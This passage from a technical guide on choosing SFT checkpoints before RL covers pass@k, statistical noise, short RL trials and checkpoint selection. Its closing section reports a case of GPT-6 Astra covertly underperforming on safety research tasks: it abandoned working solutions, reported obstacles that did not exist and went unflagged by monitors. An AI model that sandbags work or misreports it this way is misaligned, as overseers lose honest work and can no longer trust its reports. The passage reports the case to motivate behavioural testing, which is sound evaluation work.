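| Agreement between training and sampling software | Risk of biased updates and collapse | One pass of the training software over existing answers |

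Pass@k is by far the most expensive of the first three tests, so it is tempting to measure it only before RL. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* gives a reason to repeat it afterwards. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) tested two checkpoints of a public GRPO run on 135 problems, with 320 answers to each:

| RL step | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.1 | 63.3 | 75.0 |
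| 450 | 42.9 | 57.0 | 62.1 |

Most users would prefer the later model. But a team planning a second round of RL, or using the model to write varied SFT examples for the next model, would want to know that it no longer solved about an eighth of the problems, even with 256 attempts.

Tests of models that use tools should also count tool calls. *PRIOR* (2026) compared SFT datasets of about the same size whose solutions used different numbers of calls. The models trained on them had similar accuracy during RL, but their tool use developed very differently.

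Every model should get the same prompts, sampling temperature, token limit and grader. The code that extracts the answer from the model's text needs particular care, since base models often haven't learned the expected format. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), one model scored 51.5% under lenient grading and 1.0% under strict grading. Scoring the same saved answers both ways takes almost no extra compute, and a large gap means the model has a formatting problem.

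### Cheap checks first

Running all six models through every test would be a wasteful way to find a missing line of code. A sensible order is:

1. Read some SFT examples exactly as the trainer receives them, and some answers from each checkpoint.
2. Test the SFT software by splitting the same batches in two different ways, then compare the training and sampling software's probabilities on a few hundred answers.
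3. Measure pass@1, answer length, outside tasks and conduct at every saved checkpoint.
4. Sample the RL problems in groups of the size that RL will use, and count the groups with mixed rewards. Measure pass@k on the checkpoints that still look promising.
5. Run short RL trials.
6. Run full RL from the best two or three checkpoints and from the base model.
7. Repeat both stages with new random seeds for any difference that matters.

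The first step would have caught several failures in *Singularity-Bench* (2026), where AI agents trained checkpoints that then all went through the same RL stage. Some of the worst checkpoints were trained on solutions that the agents' code had cut off before the answer and then marked as complete. Others were trained on solutions split across several training sequences. The loss curve would look normal in both cases.

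Verma lists what to check first when a run has gone wrong, depending on the symptom. If the reward stays at zero, Verma checks whether rewards differ within groups, whether the answer-reading code works and whether the model gets credit for the right format. If the reward rises while test scores fall, Verma examines the parts of the reward and the model's actual behaviour. If a score won't reproduce, Verma checks the number of test problems, the sampling settings and the answer-reading code. The list comes from one practitioner's experience with runs on one or a few GPUs, so other faults may be common on a large cluster.

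### When a short RL trial helps

Some differences between checkpoints don't show up until RL begins. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained model and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining text. After identical SFT, the six scored within about a point of one another on instruction following, refusals and general ability. The same further training then produced very different results across the six, whether it used RL or direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

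*Probe with Participation Trophies* reports an even larger gap. Two pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 both solved 3.5% of a set of grade-school maths problems before RL. After RL with a reward for correct answers, the earlier checkpoint reached 8.5% at best and the later one 55.0%. But the 3.5% is based only on each model's single most likely answer, so pass@k might have distinguished the checkpoints without any RL.

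In a careful trial, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares RL from two SFT checkpoints, one of which had extra training on agent tasks before SFT. Both runs lasted 20 updates, with 256 prompts per update and 16 answers per prompt, and used the same prompts in the same order with the same random seed. The checkpoint with extra training averaged a reward of 0.308, against 0.295 for the other, and its answers were 12% shorter.

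A reward gap of 1.3 points in one pair of runs could easily disappear with another seed. The difference in formatting errors is more convincing. Each run generated about 82,000 answers, and roughly 25 had formatting errors in the run from one checkpoint, compared with 280 in the run from the other. Short trials are good at exposing such faults, as well as loops, disagreement between the two engines and groups with identical rewards.

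That trial is less useful for picking a checkpoint because it kept only prompts that each model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. This ensures that both models have something to learn. But one checkpoint may be better because it can learn from more of the prompts, and the filter hides that advantage. A team choosing between checkpoints should therefore run the trial on the prompts it will use in the real run.

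Trials predict the final ranking less reliably. In *Singularity-Bench*, every checkpoint got five hours of RL. Two agents, running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, removed the reasoning from their examples and trained on short final answers. Their models answered quickly and completed 200 to 250 RL updates, but solved only 9% to 11% of problems from AMC, a mathematics competition. The agent running Claude Opus 5.5 kept the full reasoning and trained its model to finish it. That model completed only 97 updates but solved 28.6% of the problems.

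The comparison concerns how fast the runs went, and the agents' recipes also differed in other ways. But early scores can also favor the model that ends up worse. In the vision-language experiments in *SFT or RL?*, the model with SFT started RL with four times the reward of the model without it, but finished with a lower reward.

Limozin and colleagues' *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* reports that 50 steps of RL at five times the usual learning rate produced about 70% of the maths gain that 500 steps did. A team can therefore learn a lot from a trial that is tuned to be short, but it may learn much less from stopping a normal run after 50 steps.

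A team can use trials to eliminate checkpoints gradually. For example, with eight candidates and a full run of 1,000 updates, the team could run all eight for 20 updates, continue four to 100 and run two to the end. That takes 160 + 320 + 1,800 = 2,280 updates, compared with 8,000 for eight full runs. The first cut should remove only checkpoints that are clearly failing. At the second cut, a checkpoint that started slowly but has a high pass@k is worth keeping.

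### How large a difference has to be

If a model gets one attempt at each of n problems and solves a share p of them, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 30 problems and a score of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/30) = 0.091, or about 9 points. The same model could easily score 41% or 59% on another 30 problems of the same difficulty. If you test two models on different sets of 30 problems, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 13 points.

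Sampling more answers per problem helps less than one might expect. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Going from one answer per problem to 64 cuts the standard error from 9.1 points to 7.3. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the choice of problems, and only adding problems will reduce it. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. At a score of 50%, that increase cuts the standard error from 8.3 points to 2.2.

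Testing both models on the same problems also helps, because only the problems on which they differ affect the gap between their scores. If one model alone solves 60 of 500 problems and the other alone solves 40, the first leads by 4 points, with a standard error of about √(60 + 40)/500, or 2.0 points. Treating the two scores as independent would raise the standard error to about 3.2 points and make the same lead look like chance.

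Some noise comes from the testing software, and the simplest way to measure it is to test an unchanged model repeatedly. *RankCast* (2026), which proposes a faster way to run mixture-of-experts models, did this ten times on its smaller benchmarks. It split the ten results into two halves in every possible way and found the gap between the halves that 95% of the splits stayed below. The new method never lowered a score on those benchmarks by more than that gap. Three of 38 more detailed comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, but about two would be expected by chance.

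#### Repeating both stages

Random seeds affect the order of the SFT examples as well as the answers sampled in RL. If a team trains s SFT models and runs RL r times from each, the variance of the average final score is

σ²(SFT)/s + σ²(RL)/(s × r)

where σ(SFT) and σ(RL) are the spreads that each stage's seeds cause in the final score. Suppose both are 2 points. Four RL runs from one SFT checkpoint give a standard error of √(4 + 1) = 2.2 points. One RL run from each of four SFT checkpoints gives √(1 + 1) = 1.4 points, for the same amount of RL.

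Published comparisons often repeat only RL, which is enough to show that one particular checkpoint is better than another. To show that one SFT recipe is better than another, researchers also have to repeat SFT, which usually takes less compute than repeating RL.

#### Picking the best checkpoint

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, as with the peak SFT score in the card game. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes RL runs in which Microsoft's developers chose the models to ship partly with a quick test of 19 items. The lowest score was 14, and both shipped models had the highest score in their run. For a model that solves 85% of such items, the standard error is about 1.6 items, so chance could explain much of the range. Each run had consecutive checkpoints that all scored at least 18, which looks more like real improvement,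 although neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model tested on the same 19 items, so chance could raise all their scores together.

*Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) avoided this bias by separating checkpoint selection from final testing. It compared six checkpoints on 150 development items, chose the one from step 100, and only then ran the final test of 945 items. A team that compares SFT recipes by their best RL checkpoints needs this separation even more, because it selects first the best checkpoint for each recipe and then the best recipe.

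Peaks can also be real but brief. In one experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies* assigned rewards at random, regardless of whether an answer was correct. Of 96 runs started from OLMo-2 checkpoints in the later phase of pretraining, 35 reached 50% at some scheduled test, but only 15 finished at that level. Reporting peaks instead of final scores would have more than doubled the number of successes.

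Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints is a good defence against fluctuating scores. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared 12 pairs of models on a grammar benchmark, and in five or six pairs, which model scored higher depended on which checkpoints were averaged. Its results on practical tasks were much steadier. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda found that both average scores and scores on individual test items fluctuate during training, and studied ways of combining several checkpoints to reduce this.

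### Newer predictors

Pass@k at large k and validation loss are still the best-supported predictors. Several recent papers try to explain why a checkpoint isn't ready for RL, which would help a team decide what to do about it.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tests separately whether the model can ever produce a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step when told which one to do. Qu measures the first with pass@k. For the second, Qu tests every step on its own and takes the lowest success rate, since one unreliable step is enough to spoil a solution.

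If the model already produces some complete solutions, RL can make them more common. If it knows every step but never puts them together, it needs easier problems, rewards for partial progress or examples of whole solutions. If it can't do some of the steps, it needs to learn them first.

The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Qu trained three small models with different SFT examples and ran the same GRPO on each, with three seeds. Each cell shows pass@64 before RL, then pass@1 after it, on problems that combine two to four operations:

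| SFT examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3 → 17 | 2 → 23 | 9 → 40 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18 → 45 | 63 → 98 | 7 → 31 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89 → 99 | 99 → 99 | 53 → 87 |

The models in the fourth row performed F and G perfectly when tested on each separately. Two of them still learned nothing from RL because they never completed a combination that it could reward. A hundred examples of combinations were enough for them to start learning from RL.

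Gemma is the exception. Qu went back to the training problems and found that, before RL, Gemma had solved six of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts per problem. Qu concludes that teams should check success on the RL problems as well as on the test. Sample size may matter just as much. If Gemma solved each of those six problems only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, there is a 64% chance that the 9,600 answers in the held-out test would contain no successes.

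The step test is less convincing so far. The models in the third row almost always failed G when tested on it alone, yet they used it correctly inside some complete solutions and improved during RL. Qu acknowledges that the step test hasn't yet been shown to add anything to pass@k. Gemma's results suggest it might, since Gemma finished higher in the fourth row than in the third, although its pass@64 had been slightly lower. Real maths problems will be harder to analyse, because they rarely divide into known steps and often have several solutions.

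Qu also proposes giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. If its success rate jumps after a particular step is included, the model probably gets stuck at that step. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) used a related measure, pass@32 from partly completed coding tasks, on three base models, which scored 13.1, 34.6 and 46.9. After identical SFT, the models ranked in the same order on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, with scores of 28.5, 53.1 and 61.2. A useless measure would still rank three models correctly one time in six, and the experiment did not continue to RL.

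Counting groups with mixed rewards is a more direct check for GRPO. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) chose SFT solutions that reached the answer in different ways. The resulting OLMo3-7B checkpoint had slightly lower average accuracy than the comparison model but produced mixed rewards on more prompts. The method also improved pass@k after RL.

Entropy also takes little compute to measure. Aphale and Liu estimated it from 40 coding problems, and on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B its correlation with the best score during RL was 0.69. Pass@1 had a correlation of −0.75 on the same model, so it predicted the best score just as well once the researchers knew that lower pass@1 went with higher scores. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, pass@1 ranked the checkpoints correctly. A very low entropy is a good reason to run a trial, but a threshold from one model may not suit another.

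A team that has already trained a base model with RL can use that run to help predict which problems another run will improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that separate runs tend to improve performance on the same problems. Between checkpoints from different families, the median correlation in per-problem gains was 0.50 for one base model and 0.33 for another, and an existing checkpoint predicted the gains better than any measure of the base model alone. The team could make its trials more sensitive by testing more heavily on problems where performance is likely to change, but it would still need an ordinary sample of problems to estimate the overall score.

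*Neural Thickets* (2026) made 1,000 small random changes to the weights of each of several Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In larger models, more of the changes improved performance on some task. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) got equal or better results on most reasoning tasks by leaving the weights alone and adding random numbers to the model's output scores. The gains therefore seem to come from generating varied answers and choosing well among them. If so, pass@k is a more direct way to judge how easily RL could improve a model than counting helpful weight changes, and it has been tested against results after RL.

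### Deciding whether a model moves on

Before a team sees a checkpoint's scores, it should write down what would stop that checkpoint from going on to the next stage. Otherwise the team can always find a reason to make an exception for a checkpoint that took a week to train. The Opus 5.5 agent in *Singularity-Bench* did this on a small scale when it was choosing between two ways of lowering the learning rate at the end of training. It decided beforehand to keep the one whose model finished more of its answers.

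*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) has a useful table format for the whole pipeline. For each of five training stages, the table lists what the stage should add, what it can't provide, how the developers check it and how many hours of computing it takes. The developers based the checks on experience. In the first stage, which was more pretraining on Cantonese text, the run with the second-highest training loss had the best benchmark score, so they stopped using that loss to choose between runs.

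For a move from SFT to RL, reasonable conditions are that:

- the SFT software has passed the batch-splitting test;
- few answers are unfinished, and the training and sampling software agree about as well as they do for the base model;
- enough of the RL problems give mixed rewards;
- no test of outside skills or conduct has fallen by more than its noise, unless the team has decided to accept that loss.

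The final model should beat both its SFT checkpoint and an RL-only version of the base model on problems that weren't used to select it. Verma links every reported number to a manifest, a file recording how the run was set up. When two runs give different results, comparing their manifests line by line is often quicker than rerunning either one.

The finished model needs its own behavioural tests, because ordinary scores can hide the fact that a model isn't trying. The blogger thezvi describes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* how OpenAI's researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist during safety research. Its written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

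The researchers then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities work. The model met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the tasks described as safety research and 16% on those described as capabilities work. Because the tasks matched, a lack of ability can't easily explain the gap. One of the researchers suggested that the model might treat the safety tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing openly. Averaging the two versions would have given 13%, which would have looked like the result of a hard test.

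OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol didn't show the gap. Running the matched tasks on Astra's saved checkpoints would be a direct way to find out when the gap appeared.
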